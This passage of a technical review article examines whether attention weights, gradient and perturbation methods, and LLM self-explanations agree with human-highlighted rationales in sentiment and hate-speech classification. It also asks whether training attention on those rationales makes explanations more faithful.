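| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
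| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the verb task, a small transformer predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Rollout helped a lot, since the answer usually depends on a single noun. In sentiment classification, all three methods were almost unrelated to gradients, and the improvement over raw attention was tiny. The verb results are the better-known argument for rollout, but they don't carry over to reviews.

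### BERT and film reviews

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila tested 13 existing explanation methods on BERT against human rationales, with sentences from SST-2 as the sentiment data. The existing methods each selected three words per sentence. A selection of the results:

| Source of the selection | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.133 |
| Random choice | 0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 |
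| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.347 |
| Attention combined with gradients and relevance propagation | 0.350 |
| Network trained on human rationales | 0.398 |

BERT's raw attention matched human highlighting better than random choice did and nearly as well as the best existing method. The 95 percent confidence intervals for raw attention and the best existing method, about 0.03 on each side, overlap considerably. Attention in BERT still resembles human highlighting, but only modestly, as people had highlighted about one of the three words with the most attention.

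Rollout did much worse than random choice. Only 15 percent of the words it selected were in the human rationales. The similarity between rows may be part of the reason, since BERT has 12 layers. But it can't fully explain the result, because on hate speech rollout scored 0.356, close to raw attention's 0.362 and above the random score of 0.293. A low rollout score on SST-2 is weak evidence that a transformer's attention differs from human highlighting, because raw attention from the same model can score more than twice as high. The same caution applies to the finding by Jakobsen and colleagues that agreement fell as models grew, which rests partly on rollout.

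The trained network shows how much information averaging the heads may lose. For each token, it receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the 12 heads' attention weights from the classification token to that token, and the 12 weights in the other direction. One hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1. The network has only 417 parameters, and BERT itself doesn't change. For the test on SST-2, Mihaila trained it on rationales for hate speech and for ungrammatical sentences, so its training data included no sentiment rationales. With only the 12 weights from the classification token, it still reached an F1 of 0.397, and with only the 12 weights in the other direction, it reached 0.269. The weights from the classification token evidently contain most of the useful information, provided that the heads are kept separate.

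Some of the improvement probably comes from the network being able to select more words. If people highlighted a quarter of the words, as the random score suggests, selecting every word would give an F1 of 0.40. The network's AUC of more than 0.7 is better evidence that it had learned something about which words people highlight.

It is also somewhat unclear whose rationales the scores measure agreement with. SST-2 comes without highlights, so Mihaila had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotate the training sentences. According to the main text of the paper, two people independently annotated 436 test sentences, but an appendix says that two people verified a subset of 195 rationales produced by the language model. Both passages report an alpha of 0.84 for agreement between the two people.

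People who check a suggestion tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong, which would raise their agreement with each other. The 332 people who highlighted film reviews from scratch for Sullivan and colleagues had alphas of around 0.3. Those reviews were longer and the annotators were untrained, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But if the appendix is right, the scores partly measure how closely BERT's attention resembles another language model's choices.

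Mihaila prefers agreement with people to tests of faithfulness partly because, in fields such as medicine, law and finance, an explanation is of little use unless people can interpret it. This is a reasonable argument for plausible explanations, but measuring agreement makes the comparison with other methods uneven. The network was trained directly on human highlights to produce more of them, whereas gradients and LIME are meant to describe what the classifier responds to. Mihaila accepts that the network's output reflects the annotators' habits and should not count as ground truth.

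### The same reviews in three languages

If agreement depends mainly on what a review says, it should stay about the same when the review is translated. Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* with 250 film review sentences in English, Danish and Italian. They machine-translated the English sentences and corrected about one in six translations by hand. Native speakers with linguistic training then marked the passages that supported the label and ranked up to five words by importance.

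The two annotators for each language agreed unusually well, with kappas of 0.73 for English, 0.71 for Danish and 0.64 for Italian. When two annotators highlight equally many words, kappa converts directly into AUC:

AUC = (1 + κ) / 2

This gives a human ceiling of about 0.87 for English, far above the 0.74 for short Yelp reviews. Training, clear guidelines and shorter texts probably all contributed.

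Jørgensen and colleagues trained two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, on one or all of the languages. They didn't use attention. They scored the words with LIME and with SHAP, which estimates a word's average contribution to the prediction over many combinations of the other words. Averaged over all the models and training languages, the AUCs were:

| Language of the test sentences | SHAP | LIME |
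|---|---|---|
| English | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Italian | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Danish | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The score of 0.69 equals that of the recurrent network on short Yelp reviews. However, it is only about half of the way from chance to the agreement between two people, while the recurrent network's score was about four fifths of the way. The explanation methods and the annotators both differ, so this doesn't prove that transformers are less human-like, but it does show how much the result can depend on the annotators whose agreement sets the ceiling.

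The differences between languages were small, though Danish usually came last. Importance scores for a single sentence can still differ considerably between translations. In "A deep and meaningful film", "and" had the highest score. The Italian word for "and" also scored highest, while in Danish the word for "meaningful" scored far higher than any other. An annotator would mark "and" only as part of a longer phrase.

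The researchers also compared the word rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical rankings. The average was 0.49 for SHAP and 0.51 for LIME. LIME was thus slightly better at ranking the words, while SHAP was slightly better at finding the passages.

More accurate classifiers hardly agreed more with human rationales, as the correlation between accuracy and AUC across models, languages and methods was only 0.09. XLM-R was most accurate on English even after training on Danish or Italian, but this did not bring higher agreement with English readers. Jørgensen and colleagues take this as a sign that several strategies can produce the right label. Their results also illustrate the problem of comparing scores across texts. When they used the scores to predict which words people had marked, rescaling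 LIME's scores within each sentence raised the accuracy for English mBERT from 70 to 74 percent. Predicting that no word was marked gives 68 percent.

### Attention in large language models

Language models that generate text add another bias, toward the first tokens of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every later token can attend to the first ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favor these first tokens unless researchers correct for it. Suppose four tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to. The last token gives each of the four a weight of 0.25. Multiplying two such layers, without the residual term, changes its weights to 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The first token then appears more important than the other three combined, only because of its position.

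The first token is often a marker for the start of the text and not a word at all. Suppose that such a marker takes 90 percent of the attention in the review about the "painfully slow" service, and that the weights of its ten words shrink to a tenth of their earlier values:

| | Without the start marker | With the start marker |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.905 | 0.792 |
| Pearson correlation with the human rationale | 0.57 | −0.17 |

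The order of the words hasn't changed, but the correlation now suggests that the model gives less attention to the words people highlight than to other words. AUC is much less sensitive because the marker counts as only one more unhighlighted word. Studies of language models therefore need to report whether they removed such tokens before scoring.

Randl and colleagues made the closest measurement of attention in large language models on reviews. They took 200 film reviews with the kind of highlighted passages that Zaidan and Eisner had studied, and cut each to a snippet of one to three sentences containing at least one highlight. They then asked three models to classify the snippets: Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. All three did well, with F1 scores of 0.89 or higher.

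To score the words, they multiplied each attention weight in the last layer by its gradient and averaged over the heads. On the reviews, the Pearson correlation between these scores and the human highlights was around zero for all three models. Two purely gradient-based methods did no better. Another task was to name the hazard in short food recall notices, where the answer usually depends on one or two words such as "salmonella". On this task, the attention scores of Llama 3 correlated with the highlights, but those of the Gemma models did not.

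Randl and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks, since the evidence for sentiment is spread over the whole snippet. They also note that attention and gradients often emphasize punctuation. A few large weights on punctuation could push a Pearson correlation toward zero even if the remaining words were ranked sensibly. The result therefore shows that the raw output of these methods doesn't resemble human rationales, but it doesn't establish whether attention to the actual words does.

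A search found no newer scores for raw attention in large language models on sentiment text. Researchers can measure attention only in models whose internals they can access, which excludes the strongest commercial systems.

Older results exist for other tasks. In Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters judged whether one sentence follows from another, checked claims against evidence, and identified people's medical occupations from short biographies. Each method selected as many words as the person had. These are the token F1 scores without further training:

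| | Inference | Fact-checking | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Raw attention, Llama 3 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Raw attention, Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Raw attention, Mistral | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Llama 3's attention agreed with human rationales at a level close to random, while Mistral's agreement was clearly better on two of the tasks. At first the models' labels for inference and fact-checking were little better than guesses. After Fayyaz and colleagues trained the models on these tasks, Llama 3 became much more accurate at inference, but its attention score stayed at 0.29, so low accuracy may not explain its weak agreement there.

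### Asking the model for its reasons

People can also ask a language model which words of a review decided its label. The model generates this self-explanation as ordinary text after the label, without using attention weights to select the words. On the film review snippets, Randl and colleagues found that self-explanations agreed with people far better than attention did, although individual results ranged from an exact match with the highlighted passage to no overlap. The prompt asked for as many phrases as the person had marked, which helped agreement.

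*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024; later revised under the title already cited) reports kappas of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for self-explanations on English film review sentences. If the model and the people selected equally many words, these kappas correspond to AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80. That is below the 0.87 between the two trained annotators in the English data of Jørgensen and colleagues, but close to the 0.74 between untrained annotators on short Yelp reviews. For comparison, Brandl and Eberle also scored the words with relevance propagation and with gradients multiplied by the input. These methods often selected the marker at the start of the text, which no annotator could have highlighted.

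Social media posts show a similar gap. In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues collected about 1,500 to 1,900 posts each in Amharic, English, German and Hausa, and had one trained annotator per language mark the positive and negative passages. Integrated gradients from smaller transformers matched the English annotations with F1 scores of 0.06 to 0.13. Language models prompted to tag the words scored 0.21 to 0.35.

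Both sets of scores are probably too low. Yimam and colleagues gave a word a sentiment label whenever its gradient score was not zero, so almost every word got one. Their prompt also told the language models to leave out words that went against a post's overall sentiment, although the annotators were asked to mark these words too.

Self-explanations have an advantage because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including reviews and arguments about them, and can predict what reason a person would give. Randl and colleagues describe a self-explanation as the most probable explanation given the training data. On the reviews, the words the models named did not correlate with their attention or gradient scores. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to models of up to 70 billion parameters and again found self-explanations plausible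 but not a full and accurate account of the model's decision.

To test whether self-explanations still contain words that matter to the model, Brandl and Eberle masked the words selected by human rationales, self-explanations and the two attribution methods step by step, and recorded how the prediction changed. They concluded that self-explanations do contain such words. Randl and colleagues ran a similar test, masking a fifth of the tokens at a time. For the two larger models, human highlights were among the most faithful selections on the reviews, even though the annotators had never seen the models.

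The comparison in Brandl and Eberle gives human rationales and self-explanations an advantage over attribution methods. Human rationales and self-explanations do not rank their words, so at each step the researchers masked the word that reduced the model's confidence most. For the attribution methods, they masked words in the order each method ranked them. The test measures the same drop in confidence, so choosing words by that drop would make almost any selection look better, including a random one.

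Models can also explain a label by rewriting the review so that the label changes. Anyone can check the rewrite by submitting it to the model. Randl and colleagues asked models to do this with as few changes as possible. The rewritten snippet got the opposite label in 95 percent of cases for the larger Gemma model and 94 percent for Llama 3, but only 39 percent for the smallest model. In one snippet, the reviewer complained that a film gave only hints of being a blast. Llama 3 changed only the second sentence, to say that these were more than just hints. A successful rewrite shows one change that is enough to reverse the label, but the original label may also have depended on other words.

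## Whether more agreement brings more faithfulness

Comparing existing models can show whether agreement and faithfulness occur together, but not whether one leads to the other. A more direct test is to train a model to agree with human rationales and then check whether its attention also becomes more faithful.

### Training attention on human rationales

The usual method, attention supervision, adds a penalty to the training objective:

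loss = classification loss + λ · distance between attention vector and human rationale

The classification loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. After training, the model can classify new reviews without highlights.

Zhong and colleagues used KL divergence as the distance. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen and colleagues used the mean squared error over all n words:

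squared-error penalty = (1/n) · Σ (αᵢ − rᵢ)²

For "The food was great but the service was painfully slow", with "service", "painfully" and "slow" highlighted, the penalties are:

| Attention vector | KL | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.70 | 0.209 |
| Weight of "great" moved evenly to the highlighted words | 0.27 | 0.164 |
| One third on each highlighted word | 0 | 0.133 |

Both penalties are lowest when the highlighted words share all the attention equally. They differ most when a highlighted word gets almost no attention. If "service" lost nearly all its weight to "slow", the KL penalty would triple, while the squared error would rise only to 0.215.

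Nguyen and colleagues could not get direct supervision of the softmax weights to work in their recurrent networks. They instead converted each word's attention score into a separate value between 0 and 1, and compared these values with the rationale using a version of IOU. On short Yelp-HAT reviews, this raised agreement without hurting classification. So did a penalty that used no human highlights and only pushed attention onto fewer words:

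sparsity penalty = −Σ αᵢ · log αᵢ

A model's agreement can therefore rise without any information about people's reasons. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

### Why the penalty need not change the decision

The penalty acts on the attention weights, so a model can sometimes lower it without changing how it chooses labels. The constructed classifier that relies on "but" is an example, because its attention weights have no effect on the label. Its KL penalty is 0.82, and supervision could reduce that to nearly zero by evening out the weights on the highlighted words. The classification loss would stay at 0.05, and the classifier would still rely on "but".

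The classifier that relies on "was" processes each word separately, so it would respond differently. If supervision moved all its attention to the highlighted words, its confidence in the negative label would fall from 0.97 to 0.5 and its classification loss would rise from 0.03 to 0.69. To keep both parts of the loss low, training would have to change the hidden states so that words such as "slow" carried evidence of a complaint, which would make attention to those words faithful.

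Whether more agreement brings more faithfulness thus depends on how easily evidence can bypass the supervised attention weights. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so evidence could easily bypass it.

### The attention a well-trained model would use

Human rationales may also be the wrong target. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, compared these rationales with the attention of a well-trained classifier. They studied hotel reviews, with separate labels for location, cleanliness and service, and collected 200 highlighted reviews for each aspect. They derived what they call oracle attention from a much larger labeled dataset.

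The cosine distance between the human rationales and the oracle attention averaged 0.52 to 0.59, where 0 means the two vectors are proportional and 1 means they have no words in common. Some of this distance comes from the form of the rationales. If a person highlights 13 words and the classifier spreads its attention evenly over four of them, the distance is 0.45, even though no attention falls outside the highlights.

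Bao and colleagues therefore trained a network to convert rationales into attention. They trained it on beer reviews, which had tens of thousands of labels. The attention weights came from a classifier trained on these reviews. People had highlighted only a few hundred of the reviews, so the rationales came from an existing word-selection program. An additional training term made the hidden states for beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the conversion would also work on hotel reviews. The distance between the converted rationales and the oracle attention was only 0.24 to 0.31.

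They then trained classifiers on 200 reviews with different targets for the attention weights. They ran the same experiment within the beer reviews, learning the conversion on two aspects of the beer, such as look and aroma, and applying it to a third. These are the average accuracies over three aspects:

| Target for attention | Beer reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 84.9% |
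| Human rationales | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| Converted rationales | 77.6% | 88.4% |
| Oracle attention | 78.0% | 90.0% |

Training directly on human rationales hardly helped with the hotel reviews, and it lowered accuracy for service from 87.4 to 86.4 percent. Training on the converted rationales helped much more. When an annotator highlighted "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", the conversion put most of the weight on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom".

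Bao and colleagues measured accuracy rather than faithfulness, but their results suggest that maximizing agreement can shift attention away from the words most useful to the network.

### A test of faithfulness on two datasets

Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness. Their task was to identify the sentiment one person or thing in a sentence expresses toward another, as in "I respect my collaborator". They trained a bidirectional recurrent network with a KL penalty (λ = 0.3).

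To find the word that mattered most to the network, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention, to reach this word. On GFBF, a collection of sentences about things that help or harm one another, the averages were:

| Training of the attention | Words checked to reach a highlighted word | Words checked to reach the most influential word |
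|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 8.00 | 8.46 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 |

The last column covers correct predictions. For wrong predictions, the count fell from 8.71 to 2.68, so attention also became a better guide to the network's errors. Accuracy at distinguishing helpful from harmful relations rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent.

Agreement and faithfulness clearly improved together here, but the untrained attention was unusually bad. On average, 78 percent of it fell on words ranked above the most influential one, compared with 50 percent for random weights. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", it focused on "Medicare", and training moved it to "hurt". The rationales also averaged fewer than two words. When the evidence is a single word, an accurate network will usually depend on the word that people highlight, so attention that agrees with people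 will also be faithful to the network.

The results were different on MPQA, a collection of longer sentences from news reports. Zhong and colleagues showed people the attention of the supervised and unsupervised networks. In about 700 judgments, people preferred the supervised attention 34.7 percent of the time and the unsupervised attention 18.0 percent, and the rest were ties. Yet when words were ranked by supervised attention, finding the most influential one required checking 17 words on average, and the words ranked above it received 69 percent of the attention, which is worse than random. Zhong and colleagues compare this result with a random baseline but not with the unsupervised attention, so it shows that faithfulness was poor after supervision but not whether supervision reduced it.

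They suspect the cause is the length of the MPQA rationales, which average more than four words and include words the network may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Length can't be the whole explanation, because if attention had been concentrated on a highlighted phrase of about five words that included the influential word, the extra words could have pushed that word down to fifth place, but not to seventeenth. Either the network often relied on words outside the rationale, or its attention still missed the rationale in many sentences.

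### What people thought of the explanations

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, also asked people to compare explanations, but for whole film reviews. They trained two convolutional networks on the 1,800 reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. Both networks gave each sentence a weight. One learned the weights only from the sentiment labels, and the other learned to predict which sentences contained human highlights.

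For 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, workers on Mechanical Turk saw two copies of the review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised and unsupervised weights | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Unsupervised weights and random sentences | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

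In the examples from Strout and colleagues, the unsupervised network often picked sentences about the plot, while the supervised one picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". The networks ranked the same sentence highest in only 18.6 percent of reviews, although their accuracies were close, at 90.0 and 88.5 percent.

The study did not test faithfulness, but the reviews that both networks misclassified offer a hint. The supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. Strout and colleagues wonder which is better for users, since the unsupervised network's highlights can alert them to a mistake. The supervised network's highlights might be more faithful, because they show evidence that could have misled it, or they might just be more persuasive.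 There were too few of these reviews to decide, and only an erasure test could distinguish these possibilities.

### Supervised attention in hate speech detection

The most recent results come from hate speech detection, not sentiment. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts labeled as normal, offensive or hate speech. They applied the squared-error penalty, with λ = 10, to one head in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers. They report these scores alongside earlier results for the same dataset:

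| BERT's attention | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | Average precision | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Earlier supervised system | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Squared error on one head | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The last two rows also appear in *Disagreeing Rationales*, by Muscato and colleagues. Between them, IOU-F1 rises more than fourfold and sufficiency improves considerably, but comprehensiveness stays almost the same. This might suggest that more agreement improves the sufficiency half of faithfulness but not the comprehensiveness half.

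The comparison can't establish that more agreement brings more faithfulness, because both systems had supervised attention. The earlier system used a different loss and different targets, and its agreement was lower than that of BERT without attention supervision. The new system's gain in sufficiency is 0.173 over the earlier system but only 0.070 over BERT without attention supervision, and its comprehensiveness is slightly worse than that of the same BERT model.

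Supervision may not have raised agreement in every sense. Average precision was higher without it, and the large gains were in IOU-F1 and token F1, which also depend on how many words a system selects.

Eilertsen and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by varying λ and keeping the rest of the design fixed. As λ rose from 0 to 100, the correlation between attention and human rationales went from −0.08 to 0.65, and token F1 from 0.12 to 0.68. Classification F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. They report no faithfulness scores for this experiment.

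They also found that the choice of head hardly mattered. Supervising any of the 12 heads in the layer gave an IOU-F1 between 0.53 and 0.55. If researchers can make any head's attention resemble human highlighting and the classifier performs about as well as before, the resemblance is probably weak evidence of how the classifier works. One would expect this result if the rest of BERT can carry the evidence, as the hidden states do in the "but" classifier.

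On Portuguese posts, SHAP explanations of BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, had an IOU-F1 of 0.660, a comprehensiveness of 0.846 and a sufficiency of 0.022. Supervised attention agreed with people slightly more, with an IOU-F1 of 0.716, and had a better sufficiency of −0.036, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.454. Deleting the words chosen by SHAP reduced its model's confidence almost twice as much as deleting those chosen by supervised attention. The two models were trained differently, so the gap may not come entirely from the explanations.

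### What graded targets change

Hate speech annotators often disagree, so Muscato and colleagues repeated the training with other targets, including graded ones. In English, graded targets for both labels and rationales, with KL penalties, raised average precision from 0.753 to 0.798. The classifier's predictions also moved closer to the distribution of annotators' labels. Comprehensiveness stayed about the same, going from 0.417 to 0.406, while sufficiency improved from −0.013 to −0.033.

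The Portuguese results seem at first to show a close link between agreement and faithfulness:

| Target for attention | IOU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Graded, KL penalty | 0.429 | 0.388 | 0.040 |
| Random sample of words | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Union of annotators | 0.321 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Graded, cross-entropy penalty | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.289 |

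Each drop in agreement comes with worse scores on both faithfulness tests. But the number of selected words could produce the same pattern. A system that selects too few words will match little of the human rationale. Deleting those words will barely affect the model's confidence, and keeping only them will reduce it a lot. All three scores would then be poor, even if the attention ranked the words well.

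Muscato and colleagues also report versions of the measures that use the attention weights directly, without selecting words:

| Target for attention | Average precision | Graded comprehensiveness | Graded sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 0.831 | 0.430 | 0.108 |
| Graded, KL penalty | 0.814 | 0.427 | 0.120 |
| Union of annotators | 0.763 | 0.539 | 0.097 |
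| Random sample of words | 0.694 | 0.533 | 0.095 |
| Graded, cross-entropy penalty | 0.663 | 0.554 | 0.110 |

Agreement with people is no longer linked to faithfulness. The two systems that agree best with people now have the lowest comprehensiveness, and sufficiency shows no clear trend. Across all the English systems in the study, the correlation between average precision and graded comprehensiveness was −0.28. This is weak evidence of a negative relationship, since there were only about ten systems and most were trained only once, but it does not support a positive one.

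The study also had five people rate explanations for faithfulness by judging whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the model. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness, these ratings are another measure of plausibility.

### How human rationales do on the same tests

Attention supervision treats the human rationale as the ideal. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested how faithful an explanation would be if it matched the rationale exactly. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, they used four kinds of model to run erasure tests on human rationales from six datasets, including SST and Zaidan and Eisner's film reviews.

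The human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, keeping only the rationale lowered RoBERTa's confidence more than that of much simpler models. The same human rationale can therefore look less sufficient when the classifier is more accurate.

Carton and colleagues argue that these scores mean little without a baseline. They propose dividing by the null difference, which is the confidence a model loses when it receives no text at all:

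normalized comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖r)) / (p(x) − p(empty text))

normalized sufficiency = 1 − (p(x) − p(r)) / (p(x) − p(empty text))

Both normalized scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that a review is negative, 75 percent when it sees only the rationale, and 70 percent when it sees nothing. The ordinary sufficiency is 0.15, which looks fairly good. But removing all the text lowers the model's confidence by only 0.20. The rationale therefore recovers just a quarter of the confidence that the text adds, which gives a normalized score of 0.25.

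The same problem affects the hate speech results, because different networks can have different null differences. Carton and colleagues also found that both scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had leveled off, so two systems may differ partly because of when their training stopped.

To find out what the rationales contain, they repeated the tests after removing random words from each rationale. In both sentiment datasets, the remaining words usually still supported the label, while the removed words were enough to restore the model's confidence when added back to the rest of the text. This suggests that the rationales are redundant. Film reviewers give several reasons for the same verdict, and annotators mark more of them than a model needs.

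The results for accuracy were different. When RoBERTa received only the highlighted text, it became more accurate on the film reviews but less accurate on SST. The film result may make the rationales look better than they are, because annotators chose passages that supported the correct label, which removes much of the opposing evidence that makes a review hard to classify. For SST, Carton and colleagues derived the rationales from sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so they are not highlights in the usual sense.

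### Does sufficiency predict which rationales help?

If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, training on highly sufficient rationales should help a classifier most. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* with four small transformers and 14 versions of six datasets, including SST. They trained each model three times with attention supervision and three times without.

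Supervision raised the average classification score in only six to eight of the 14 cases, depending on the model. The clearest gain was for BERT in recognizing arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics.

Sufficiency did not reliably predict where supervision would help. For BERT, the correlation between the sufficiency score and the gain from supervision was −0.49. A negative correlation is expected because lower scores are better, but this one came from only six datasets and was far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

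Kamp and colleagues found that the individual texts with the least sufficient rationales often had the most accurate predictions. They conclude that sufficiency reflects how a rationale interacts with the rest of the text, not how informative it is by itself.

Part of this finding follows from the arithmetic, because sufficiency was calculated from the model's confidence in the correct label. A score of 0.8 is possible only if this confidence is at least 0.8 for the full text, so the model must have classified the text correctly. A score of −0.8 is possible only if the confidence is at most 0.2, which with two labels means that the model was wrong. The highest scores would therefore go with correct predictions and the lowest with incorrect ones even if sufficiency had nothing to do with learning.

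### Which part of faithfulness changed

The case that faithfulness improves with agreement is strongest for sufficiency. In the hate speech experiments, supervised attention had better sufficiency than ordinary BERT attention, though the gain was modest and disappeared in some of the graded comparisons. If the gain is real, the model can reach its label from the words people highlight, which the "but" classifier cannot do.

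Comprehensiveness did not improve. A model may be able to use the highlighted words but still reach the same label without them, because the rest of the text supports it too. Making attention more human-like does not remove this other evidence. Reviews often contain redundant evidence, so supervised attention would probably face the same limit there.

The sentences in GFBF are the main exception. Their evidence was usually one or two words, and supervision moved attention to the word whose removal affected the network most. It is still uncertain whether this extends to whole reviews, because the studies by Bao, Strout, Nguyen and their colleagues did not include erasure tests. Researchers could test this by training the same network on reviews with several values of λ and deleting the same number of words each time.
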